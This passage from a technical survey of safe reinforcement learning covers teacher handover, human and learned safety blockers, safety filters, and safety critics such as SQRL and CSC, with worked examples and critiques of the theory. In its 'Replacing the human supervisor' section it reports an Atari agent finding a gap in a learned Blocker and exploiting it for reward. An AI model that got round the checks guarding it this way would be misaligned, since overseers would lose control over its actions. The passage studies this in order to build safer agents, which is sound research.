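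The experimental evidence is stronger. Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. A point robot earned reward for circling fast but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than standard methods for constrained problems, and its final returns were comparable to those of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the best-known of these methods.

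In one version of the half-cheetah test, a simple rule intervened whenever a model predicted that the next step would take the body part outside a slightly narrowed range. The robot never violated the constraint in training, but it was consistently unsafe without the rule. Wagener and colleagues think this was probably because the rule blocked every action in some states, so the agent had no safe alternative to learn. A rule that planned 16 steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without it. Larger penalties also made the unaided policies safer, but lowered their returns.

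### Withdrawing a teacher as the student improves

The adaptive teacher in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* leaves gradually. The method, SRATRL, trains a student to change lanes on a simulated highway. Its teacher learned to drive on a simpler simulated highway, where it earned reward only for distance covered. At each step $t$, the choice of driver depends on the safety cost $c$ of the step before:

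$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{teacher}} & \text{if } c_{t-1} > \tau \\ a_t^{\text{student}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cost rises from zero when the gap to another vehicle falls below 1.2 seconds of travel. At 20 metres per second that is 24 metres, so a gap of 18 metres has a cost of 0.25. Once the cost exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the teacher drives until the end of the episode.

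After each epoch of 4,000 steps, the algorithm compares the recent intervention rate $\hat{r}$, the share of steps on which the teacher drove, with a reference rate $r^*$:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau + 0.5\,(r^* - \hat{r})$$

The threshold stays between zero and a set maximum. The highest reward came with $r^* = 0.05$. At that value, if the teacher drove on 25 per cent of steps, the threshold falls by 0.10 and the teacher becomes stricter. If it drove on only 1 per cent, the threshold rises by 0.02 and the student may get closer to other cars before the teacher acts.

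This rule raises the threshold when takeovers become rarer, but a higher threshold makes takeovers rarer whether or not the student has improved. A falling takeover rate is therefore weak evidence that the student is safe, and only testing the student alone can show whether it is.

SRATRL also penalizes the student for actions the teacher would be unlikely to take, and the penalty grows while the student exceeds its safety limit. When the student learns from the teacher's experience, SRATRL gives less weight to the parts where the student would be unlikely to act the same way.

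| Policy, in medium traffic | Average reward | Crashes per episode | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 30.4 | 0.01 | 18.8 |
| Student before training | 16.3 | 0.75 | 20.3 |
| Student after training | 47.3 | 0.01 | 21.8 |
| Student trained with a fixed intervention setting | 47.0 | 0.06 | 19.3 |

The trained student drives faster than its teacher and crashes about as rarely, so it did more than copy the teacher. Keeping the threshold fixed left the student with about six times as many crashes and almost the same reward, which supports adjusting it. Across light, medium and heavy traffic, SRATRL students crashed in 1 to 2 per cent of episodes, compared with 5 to 6 per cent for a standard constrained method without a teacher. However, each training run had only 100 test episodes, so a crash rate of 1 per cent means about one crash per run.

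The student's crash rate rose to 9 per cent in a simulation that replayed recorded traffic from a Californian highway, where the constrained method crashed in 15 per cent of episodes. The mathematical analysis bounds how far the return during training can differ from the teacher's, but it does not show that the student meets its safety limit.

### Replacing the human supervisor

The oldest safeguard is a person who watches the agent and steps in. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to free that person from the task while keeping the protection. For the first four and a half hours of training on an Atari game, a person watched every frame and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect. Each time, a safe action replaced the blocked one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions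 and took over permanently.

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well.

Saunders and colleagues also examined whether the Blocker could be removed. They trained a Pong agent without blocking after the first phase, but penalized each catastrophe by more than the agent could earn in an episode. Its catastrophe rate fell but never reached zero. Agents that still had the Blocker also kept attempting catastrophes, about once in 80 episodes, long after they had mastered the game. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action.

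The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent that avoids a danger stops collecting examples of it, and later updates can erase what it learned about that danger. A penalty for interventions may therefore lose its effect if the agent keeps learning after the safeguard is removed.

The labour cost follows from a simple product:

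$$\text{time} = \text{seconds per observation} \times \frac{\text{all observations}}{\text{catastrophic ones}} \times \text{catastrophic examples needed}$$

In Pong, a human took 0.8 seconds to check each frame, and about one frame in 166 was dangerous, so collecting 120 dangerous examples took about four and a half hours. Dangerous frames were this common because an untrained agent makes frequent mistakes. Once an agent has learned to avoid the danger, only about one frame in 100,000 is dangerous, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where agents may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year of human labour.

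The scheme failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat part of that level and score more than it could on the next. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer, the Coyote. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise danger in that part of the screen, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. Retraining the Blocker after 20 minutes of correcting mistakes in the training labels cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A permanent safeguard therefore has to withstand an agent that can gain reward from any gap in it.

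Researchers are still trying to reduce the human's share of the work. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene, makes the corrections and hands back control, with a person only as a backup.

### Training with a filter that stays

If the safeguard will stay in place, the policy can learn to work with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Safety to Competence (S2C). S2C first trains a safety filter against a simulated adversary that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the task policy with the filter on, so the filter's corrections are part of the environment in which the policy learns. The same filter stays on at deployment.

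Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about a perfect filter, one that replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. Suppose two opponents train with such filters and reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Their filtered behaviour is then also an equilibrium of the original, unfiltered game, as long as both keep to safe actions. If a player could gain by switching to another safe strategy, the filter would have allowed the same switch during training, so the players would not have been at an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't cover opponents willing to take unsafe actions, or learned filters, which are never perfect.

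Wu and colleagues tested S2C in a touchdown game between four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They compared S2C with four methods that train safety and skill together, then added S2C's filter to those methods' trained policies. The table gives the simulated results for a version in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

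| Training method | Games won: no filter | Games won: filter added afterwards | Games without a violation: no filter | Games without a violation: filter added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| CPO | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

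S2C, with the filter on throughout, won 77.5 per cent of its games and avoided violations in 87.9 per cent. Adding the filter after training made three of the four other methods safer. Three of the four also won fewer games, because the filter kept having to change the actions their policies chose. In the version where both robots attack, adding the filter after training again improved safety but changed the share of games won by at most 7.4 percentage points.

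Wu and colleagues also tested a real robot against a human opponent in ten attacking and ten defending trials. S2C scored in seven of its attacks and defended successfully seven times, but it had three safety violations in the 20 trials even with its filter always on. The next best method succeeded 11 times and had six violations. These samples are small. Wu and colleagues report no test of the S2C policy with the filter off, so it is unknown how much the policy depends on it.

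### What will still exist at deployment

Whether to withdraw the safeguard depends mainly on whether designers can deploy it with the robot. The 16-step planner of Wagener and colleagues ran on 64-core servers, and a human supervisor can't follow every robot that a company sells. Without that option, the agent has to learn to be safe without the safeguard. Penalizing the agent for interventions is the best-supported way to achieve this, provided it always has an action that avoids the penalty. Designers should also freeze the agent's policy when they remove the safeguard, or restore the safeguard whenever the agent resumes learning.

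If the safeguard can stay, removing it gives up protection for little benefit, and training with it from the start avoids the loss of skill that adding a filter after training can cause. Engineers should also check what the safeguard relies on. The filter of Wu and colleagues ran on the robot's own computer, but it got the opponent's position from tracking stations at the corners of the field and a tracker worn by the opponent. Outside that field, the robot would need another way to locate people.

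Gradual withdrawal makes most sense when the teacher is safe but poor at the task, so the student has to surpass it, and when the handover takes place in a simulator or another setting where failures do little harm. SRATRL meets both conditions, but its results don't justify the same handover on a real road.

Before removing a safeguard, engineers can freeze the policy and count how often the safeguard intervenes. By the reasoning in CISR's proof of eventual safety, the share of episodes with an intervention is how often the agent would have faced a dangerous state without help. If 300 episodes pass without an intervention, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent. That may be good enough for a robot that carries glasses, but a robot that works beside people would need a far longer test.

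## How does a critic learn which actions lead to failure?

When a teacher has no way to rescue the agent, a safety critic can learn from labelled failures to estimate how likely each action is to lead to one. Srinivasan and colleagues' method, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), trains such a critic in a source setting and then uses it to screen the agent's actions on a new task.

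Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) used an earlier form of this idea in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They defined the risk of a policy as the probability of entering an error state, and looked for good policies whose risk stays below a user-chosen threshold. Their algorithm weighed risk against reward, and they applied it to a tank with random inflows that feeds a distillation column. SQRL also uses the risk estimate to block individual actions, and carries the estimate over from one task to the next.

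### From a label to a probability

Let $\mathcal{I}(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 if it isn't. As in CISR, a failure ends the episode, so the sum of the labels, averaged over many episodes, is the probability of failure. The critic in SQRL estimates a discounted version of it:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_{\text{safe}}^{\,k}\, \mathcal{I}(s_{t+k})\Big]$$

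To turn this into something an agent can learn step by step, separate the present state from the future. If the present state is a failure, the sum is 1 and the episode is over. Otherwise the present adds nothing, and what remains is the same sum started one step later and multiplied by $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. The result is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one step through the value of the next:

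$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \mathcal{I}(s) + \big(1-\mathcal{I}(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there.

Take the arm that carries glasses. A steady glass tilts with probability 0.5 and otherwise reaches the shelf. If the arm keeps its speed, a tilted glass starts to slip with probability 0.4; if the arm slows down, with probability 0.05. A slipping glass falls half the time. A glass on the shelf is safe and has the value 0. With a discount of 0.7, the usual setting in SQRL, the values follow from the bottom of the chain upwards:

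| State and action | Calculation | Critic's value | True probability of a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass dropped | label | 1 | 1 |
| Slipping | 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Tilted, arm keeps its speed | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.35 | 0.098 | 0.2 |
| Tilted, arm slows down | 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.35 | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| Steady, arm will keep its speed if the glass tilts | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.098 | 0.034 | 0.1 |

A real agent doesn't know these probabilities. It records what happened at each step, and the training algorithm adjusts a neural network until the two sides of the equation roughly agree on the recorded steps. Risk estimates therefore spread backwards from failures to the states that precede them. If every estimate starts at zero, the first drops raise the estimate for a slipping glass, later updates raise it for a tilted glass, and the estimate for a steady glass rises last.

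According to *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), an agent that learns Geibel's risk function has to visit error states, such as car collisions and helicopter crashes, many times before it can avoid them.

### What discounting does to the estimate

In the table, the critic's value for the steady glass is about a third of the true probability, entirely because of the discount. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) use the same kind of critic in *Recovery RL* and note that with a discount of 1, its value would equal the true probability of a future violation.

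Discounting is still used because it makes learning stable. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, a study of agents that adapt quickly to new tasks, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) point out that the undiscounted equation is generally not a contraction, so repeated updates may not shrink the errors in the estimates. With a discount, each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to a single answer.

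They also show that their discounted safety value is the probability that the agent would stay safe until the episode ended, if every step had a $1-\gamma$ chance of being the last. The critic in SQRL counts failures instead of safe steps, so its value is the probability that the agent would fail by then. At a discount of 0.7, such an episode would last only 2.3 further steps on average.

The critic therefore gives little weight to distant failures. A failure $k$ steps away counts for $0.7^k$. SQRL's default risk threshold is 0.1, so an action that will certainly lead to a fall in seven steps under the current policy has a value of 0.082 and is allowed. One step later, the value is 0.118, and SQRL rejects the action. That may be early enough for an arm that can stop almost at once, but it is too late for a running robot that needs ten steps to regain its balance.

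Small risks that persist cause a different problem. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Suppose that an agent fails with the same probability $h$ at every step, whatever it does. The critic's value is then

$$Q_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\gamma h}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

With a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.05, the highest failure risk that passes the critic's check is just under 2.3 per cent per step. At a constant risk of 2.25 per cent, the critic's value is 0.0499, so the agent passes the check at every step. Its probability of failing within 200 steps is still $1 - 0.9775^{200}$, or about 99 per cent.

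A discount of 0.99 would give the same agent a value of 0.69, and the check would stop it. The largest constant risk that passes the check would then be about 0.05 per cent per step, which still adds up to about 10 per cent over 200 steps. Without a discount, any constant risk adds up to certain failure over an episode with no time limit, so the critic would reject every action. Designers therefore have to interpret a threshold of 0.05 together with the discount and the length of the task, rather than as a failure rate of 5 per cent per episode.

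There is some direct evidence that a discount of 0.7 is too low. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) tested SQRL's learning rule on two simple control problems whose safe states can be calculated exactly. In one of them, a particle with limited acceleration has to stay between two boundaries. A discount of 0.9 worked better than 0.7. The critic found most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the choice of threshold. This is to be expected, because an unavoidable failure has a value near 1 when it is close and near 0 when it is far off, so no single threshold fits both cases.

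Discounting makes a critic underestimate risk when it estimates the probability of failure, but overestimate risk when it estimates the probability of success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability that the agent reaches its goal without failing on the way. Its estimates with a fixed discount were too cautious, and a correction factor made them much less so.

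### Pre-training: finding the edge where failures are cheap

During pre-training, the agent works on the source task while the current critic screens its actions. After each round, the algorithm stores the new experience, updates the critic and then updates the policy. The policy learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for doing the task.

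This variety matters for safety because an agent that settled early on one reliable way of carrying a glass would never tilt it, and the critic would have no data on tilted glasses when a later task required faster movement. Random variation rarely tests the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, so SQRL deliberately picks sampled actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. If the estimate was too low, the agent fails and the label corrects the critic.

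A critic that learns from all of the agent's stored experience, including its clumsy early attempts, estimates the risk of a mixture of past policies. Suppose that an early policy kept its speed when the glass tilted, the present one slows down, and the critic averages the two equally. It then gives a tilted glass a risk of 0.055 and a steady one 0.019, while the correct values for the present policy are 0.012 and 0.004. Because it overestimates the risk, the critic blocks actions that are no longer dangerous. In principle, the training algorithm can correct for old data by drawing the next action $a'$ in the Bellman equation from the present policy, but the correction is imperfect when the critic is a neural network trained on limited data.

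SQRL therefore keeps a second, smaller store that holds only episodes from the latest policy, and trains the safety critic on that. Srinivasan and colleagues report that this seems to give better estimates of failure probability. In their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot fell less often in pre-training when they continually updated the critic this way than when they didn't, and it later earned much more reward on its new task. They attribute the higher reward to a less pessimistic critic.

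The critic also has to learn from the policy it constrains. Keeping speed with a slightly tilted glass is dangerous if the arm will go on accelerating, but much less so if the critic will block the next dangerous action. SQRL therefore collects the critic's data with the screening switched on. The implementation departs from the theory by drawing $a'$ in the Bellman equation from the unscreened policy. Early in training the critic rates most actions as likely to fail, and Srinivasan and colleagues found that if $a'$ came from the screened policy, the critic would reject most of the safe actions that lead to more reward. Using the unscreened policy probably makes the critic overestimate risk somewhat later on, wherever the screening would have removed a bad next action.

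Designers choose the threshold and the discount during pre-training too, because trying out different values on the target task would be unsafe.

### Fine-tuning: masking and a penalty

On the target task the agent starts with the pre-trained policy and the pre-trained critic. At each step the program samples several actions from the policy and masks those whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, which means that it sets their probability to zero:

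$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program then picks one of the remaining actions at random, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. With a threshold of 0.1 and five sampled actions whose risks are 0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.40, it chooses between the first two. If every sample is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest risk. In the experiments, these fallback actions usually steadied the robot, which then earned little reward for the rest of the episode.

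Masking changes what the agent does but not what its policy proposes. A policy that chases reward may drift towards actions the critic refuses, and the mask then has less and less to choose from. If nine in ten proposals are too risky, a sample of ten contains no acceptable action about 35 per cent of the time, even though acceptable actions exist. SQRL therefore adds a safety term to the quantity that the policy maximises:

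$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_{\text{target}}(s,a) + \text{(entropy term)} + \nu\,\big(\epsilon - Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a')\big) \big]$$

The entropy term is SAC's usual incentive for varied actions. The multiplier $\nu$ sets how much reward is needed to offset one unit of risk. Like the penalty weight in CISR, it rises while the actions the policy proposes are too risky on average and falls when they are not.

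The fine-tuning algorithm printed by Srinivasan and colleagues updates the policy and the multipliers but not the critic. The critic therefore still estimates what would happen if the pre-trained policy took over after the next action. As the new policy diverges from the pre-trained one, these estimates become less accurate for the new policy, and the critic does not learn from falls on the target task.

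Masking also discards an action completely even when a slight change would make it safe. A later method, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), adjusts the proposed action $u^0$ instead:

$$u^\star = u^0 + \frac{[\,c - g^\top u^0\,]_+}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\; g$$

The vector $g$ is the direction in which the estimated safety rises fastest, and $c$ is the safety level the action has to reach. The bracket with the plus sign is zero if the action already reaches $c$, so safe actions pass unchanged. Otherwise, the method moves the action along $g$ as far as the constraint requires. The term $\sigma$ measures how much the estimates of several critics differ, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. Because $\sigma$ is in the denominator, the correction shrinks as the estimates diverge. This avoids large corrections based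 on a poor estimate, but it also gives the agent more freedom when the risk is uncertain.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning has a discounted failure probability of at most $\epsilon$. The agent would therefore be safe during learning, not only at the end. They say they made the assumptions for the analysis and that these do not hold in their experiments, so the theorem's value depends on how far each assumption is from being true.

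The proof that all successive policies are safe assumes that the critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced. No neural network trained on a finite number of falls is exact, and the errors are likely to be largest for rare failures. The proof also requires a critic that matches each new policy, which the printed algorithm does not provide.

Another assumption is that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent will meet in fine-tuning. A robot that moves on to a faster gait will almost certainly violate this assumption, because it will reach speeds that are not in the data. How well a critic works after such changes is a general question about transfer.

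The theorem further assumes that an action which can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above $\epsilon$. This is meant to ensure that the critic detects every such action, but many real hazards are less likely than that. A foot that slips once in a hundred steps violates the assumption, and so does the agent above that fails 2.25 per cent of the time. The assumption is also slightly too weak for the proof, because the critic discounts even a failure on the next step. With a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.05, an action that fails at once with probability 0.06 and is otherwise harmless has a value of 0.042, so the critic accepts it. The proof needs a probability above $\epsilon/\gamma$, which is about 0.071 here.

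Finally, every safe state must offer an action that has some chance of leading to another safe state. The slipping glass meets this condition, since it ends up on the shelf half the time, but every action there has a risk of failure far above a threshold of 0.05. Masking requires an action below the threshold in every state the agent can reach. SQRL cannot guarantee this in practice, so it needs the rule of taking the least risky action.

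### Three simulated tests

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated problems. They compared it with plain SAC, which has no safety critic, and with four earlier methods for cautious learning. All of them went through the same pre-training and fine-tuning. Worst-case policy gradients (WCPG) optimise the return in predicted bad cases. Ensemble SAC uses ten critics of the task reward to get a conservative estimate. CPO limits expected cost, and a risk-sensitive method based on Geibel and Wysotzki's work subtracts the estimated risk from the reward. SQRL's networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and fine-tuning lasted 500,000 steps by default.

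| Test | What counts as failure | Steps per episode | Pre-training steps | Failures with SQRL during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation past lava | Falling into a pit | 30 | 50,000 | About 1% |
| Four-legged robot | Falling over | 500 | 500,000 | About 5% |
| Cube in a robot hand | Dropping the cube | 100 | 1,000,000 | Fewest of all methods |

In the "drunk spider" navigation test, random noise disturbs each movement. A narrow bridge between two lava pits leads straight to the goal, and a longer path goes around the pits. Every method learned to reach the goal well, but only SQRL was safe while it learned, with a fall rate of about 1 per cent. The discount was 0.65.

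In the same environment, with stronger noise and a threshold of 0.05, the agent took the long way round. With a threshold of 0.2, it consistently went straight between the pits over several trials. A designer can therefore use the threshold to choose how much risk an agent takes, but these results don't show that the agent's failure rate matches the threshold.

The quadruped, a simulated Minitaur, learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. With SQRL, it fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning, and with unconstrained SAC it fell about three times as often. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily. SAC's performance collapsed repeatedly when it tried new gaits that made the robot fall, because each fall ended the episode early and the agent lost the remaining reward. A physical robot that fell as often as the SQRL agent would still need a sturdy body or a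 soft floor.

Srinivasan and colleagues also changed the dynamics. In one variant they raised the friction of the feet by 25 per cent in fine-tuning, and in another they randomized the friction and the masses of the body and legs. They report that SQRL could still learn safely, which is encouraging for a critic trained in a simulator. But a 25 per cent increase in friction is a mild change, and may even help a robot keep its footing.

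The hardest test used a simulated five-fingered Shadow Hand with 24 degrees of freedom. In pre-training, the hand turned a cube by a quarter turn in one of four directions, and in fine-tuning it had to add another eighth of a turn. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but plain SAC earned more reward. Srinivasan and colleagues call the safety policy overly cautious in this task. Turning the cube further requires loosening the grip in ways that led to drops earlier, and a critic that does not learn from the new task cannot learn which of them are now safe.

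None of these figures includes failures in pre-training. Leaving them out is fair if the source setting is a simulator, where a fall does no damage. If it is a laboratory with a real robot, falls can do damage, and the figures should include them.

### Results from other researchers

Later comparisons were less favourable to SQRL. Thananjeyan and colleagues, who include two of SQRL's authors, gave SQRL and their own method the same critic, pretrained on the same recorded violations. Their method, which hands control to a separate recovery policy when the critic predicts danger, achieved more successes per violation than SQRL in all six simulated tasks. Because the critic was the same, the difference must come from how each method uses its predictions.

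*Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) tested SQRL on four balancing tasks with a pole or a cart, three of which reward the agent for operating close to the limit of safety. SQRL had about as many unsafe episodes as plain SAC with a penalty of 30 points per failure on every task except the one where the pole has to swing back and forth. On that task, SQRL had more unsafe episodes than SAC and did not learn the task. The paper's own method, which learns a model of the dynamics and keeps the agent inside a region that it can certify as safe, had no unsafe episodes. It worked only on systems with two to four state variables, far fewer than a quadruped has.

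*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) tested SQRL on four simulated walking and running robots against a method that uses a learned model to predict ten steps ahead and penalises predicted failures. The model-based method earned similar or higher returns with far fewer violations. Its agent can learn from predicted falls, while SQRL's critic needs real ones.

These comparisons don't reproduce the conditions Srinivasan and colleagues designed SQRL for. In the original experiments, the agent learned its policy and critic together on an easier version of the task, trying actions near the limit of what was safe. The balancing tests instead gave SQRL 40,000 steps of recorded safe and unsafe behaviour, and gave SAC a safe starting policy. The walking tests used the SQRL code that Thananjeyan and colleagues had written for their own comparison. An agent can't practise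 near the limit of safety with a fixed set of recordings, so the poor results are stronger evidence against masking with a critic trained on recorded data than against SQRL's full two-stage procedure.

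## What happens when the critic is wrong or finds no safe action?

A safety critic can fail to protect an agent for two reasons. It may rate a dangerous action as safe, usually because it has little data on that action. Or it may correctly rate every available action as risky, in which case a method that can only reject actions gives the agent no alternative. More accurate estimates help with the first problem, but in the second the agent needs a way to get back to safety.

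A critic that screens actions tends to let through those whose risk it has underestimated. Suppose ten untried actions each lead to failure with probability 0.2, the critic blocks any action whose estimated risk is above 0.1, and its estimates scatter evenly around the true value. It allows only actions whose risk it has underestimated by at least half, so the agent takes a dangerous action even though the estimates are right on average. Overestimates reduce reward instead, and they can persist because an agent that never tries an action gets no data to correct them.

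### Raising the estimate for unfamiliar actions

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to overestimate risk. Their method, Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), does not need a source setting, so the agent can learn from the start in the environment where its failures have real consequences. The method needs only a label for failure, but the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can learn to predict failure.

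The overestimate comes from an extra term in the critic's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{data},\, a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The squared term is standard and pulls the estimate towards $y$, the value that the Bellman equation gives for the recorded step. The term multiplied by $\alpha$ lowers the estimates for actions in the recorded data and raises them for actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. This raises the estimated risk when the policy chooses actions that are not in the data; otherwise, the two effects cancel. Bharadhwaj and colleagues took this term from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data, and reversed its sign.

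For a single state, the estimates that minimise this loss have a simple form. If action $a$ makes up a share $\beta(a)$ of the recorded actions, and the policy chooses it with probability $\pi(a)$, its estimate moves away from $y$ by

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the arm carried the glass slowly in 90 per cent of the recorded steps and fast in 10 per cent, and that its current policy chooses each speed half the time. Let $\alpha$ be 0.05 and $y$ be 0.08 for both speeds. The estimate for fast carrying rises to 0.28, but the estimate for slow carrying falls to 0.058. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate is 0.169, about twice what it should be. The critic therefore overestimates the risk on average but slightly underestimates it for the familiar action, which matters because screening checks each action separately.

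To choose an action, CSC samples from the policy until it finds one whose estimated risk is at or below a threshold $\epsilon$. The threshold moves during training:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat{V}_{\text{prev}})$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat{V}_{\text{prev}}$ is the failure rate in the previous round of episodes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 3 per cent and a recent failure rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate was 5 per cent, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. A neural network is unlikely to estimate probabilities this precisely. In practice, CSC samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, whether or not it passes. Read literally, this rule means the threshold does not affect which action is chosen. The limit $\chi$ still affects the policy update, which penalises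 estimated risk and restricts how far the policy may change at once.

### How much the failure bound guarantees

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each policy update satisfies

$$V_{\text{new}} \le \chi + \zeta + B - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad B = \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{2\delta}$$

The term $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the extra risk of the policy's actions. The term $B$ allows for the change of policy. It grows with the policy step size, $\delta$, which limits how much the new policy can differ from the old one, as measured by KL divergence. It also grows with $\epsilon_C$, the maximum expected safety advantage, which is the largest average change in risk, in any state, from choosing an action with the new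 policy instead of the old.

The experiments used $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Even if $\epsilon_C$ is only 0.01, $B$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 \times 0.01}{0.01^2} \approx 14$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the overestimation term cancels this. That would take a $\Delta$ of about 0.14, fourteen times the largest real change in risk. The paper also derives a condition that doesn't require knowing $\epsilon_C$, but at these settings $\Delta$ would have to exceed 28. The method caps its risk estimates at 1, so $\Delta$ can't exceed 2. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the paper's own experiments.

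Smaller policy steps would not make the bound useful in practice, because bringing $B$ down to 0.01 with the same $\epsilon_C$ would require a $\delta$ about two million times smaller, and the policy would then hardly learn. Another theorem, that total failures grow more slowly than the amount of experience if $\chi$ shrinks over time, depends on the same cancellation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold early in training, when the critic is inaccurate, and that a very large overestimate would leave the agent with no acceptable action.

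### CSC in five simulated tasks

The experiments support CSC more strongly than the theory does. In two of the five tasks, a robot drives through a maze with traps and fails after spending 25 time steps inside them. The robot is a simple point in one task and a car in the other. In two more tasks, a robot arm has to push a block across a table, without toppling it in one and without letting it leave a marked area in the other. In the last, a four-legged Laikago robot has to walk without falling, starting from a policy that can already stand.

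Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared CSC with unconstrained learning, learning with a 10-point penalty per failure, CPO, and an ensemble of 20 safety critics. CSC's failure rate was up to 50 per cent lower than that of earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. CPO and the ensemble also brought their failure rates close to zero, but later in training, so they accumulated more failures.

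With $\chi$ set to zero, CSC agents still failed quite often at first. Across the limits tested, the failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps, which is a long time for a physical robot to be unsafe. In the car task, the critic did better when it started with 1,000 steps that people had labelled safe or unsafe.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tried values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for $\alpha$, the weight on pessimism, and found almost no difference in performance. This makes the method easy to tune, but it also means that some of the improvement may come from taking the safest of 100 sampled actions rather than from the pessimism. The researchers expect the method to fail on tasks that are hard to do safely at all, such as ones where the agent struggles to stay stable, and suggest using a curriculum of easier tasks in those cases.

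### Rescuing the agent with a second policy

Pessimism can keep an agent away from some dangerous states, but it doesn't help the agent escape one. A separate policy can learn to do that. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains such a policy to undo what the task policy has done. The reset policy earns reward for returning the robot to its starting state, and its Q-function also serves as a safety check. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the value of an action is the probability that the robot can still get back after taking it. When that value falls below a minimum, the reset policy takes over before the robot carries out the action.

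In a small grid world, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without lengthening training. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, Eysenbach and colleagues matched the reward of standard training with half as many manual resets, though more slowly. A two-legged robot running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as with standard training and earned considerably more reward, probably because it spent less time in states it could not leave.

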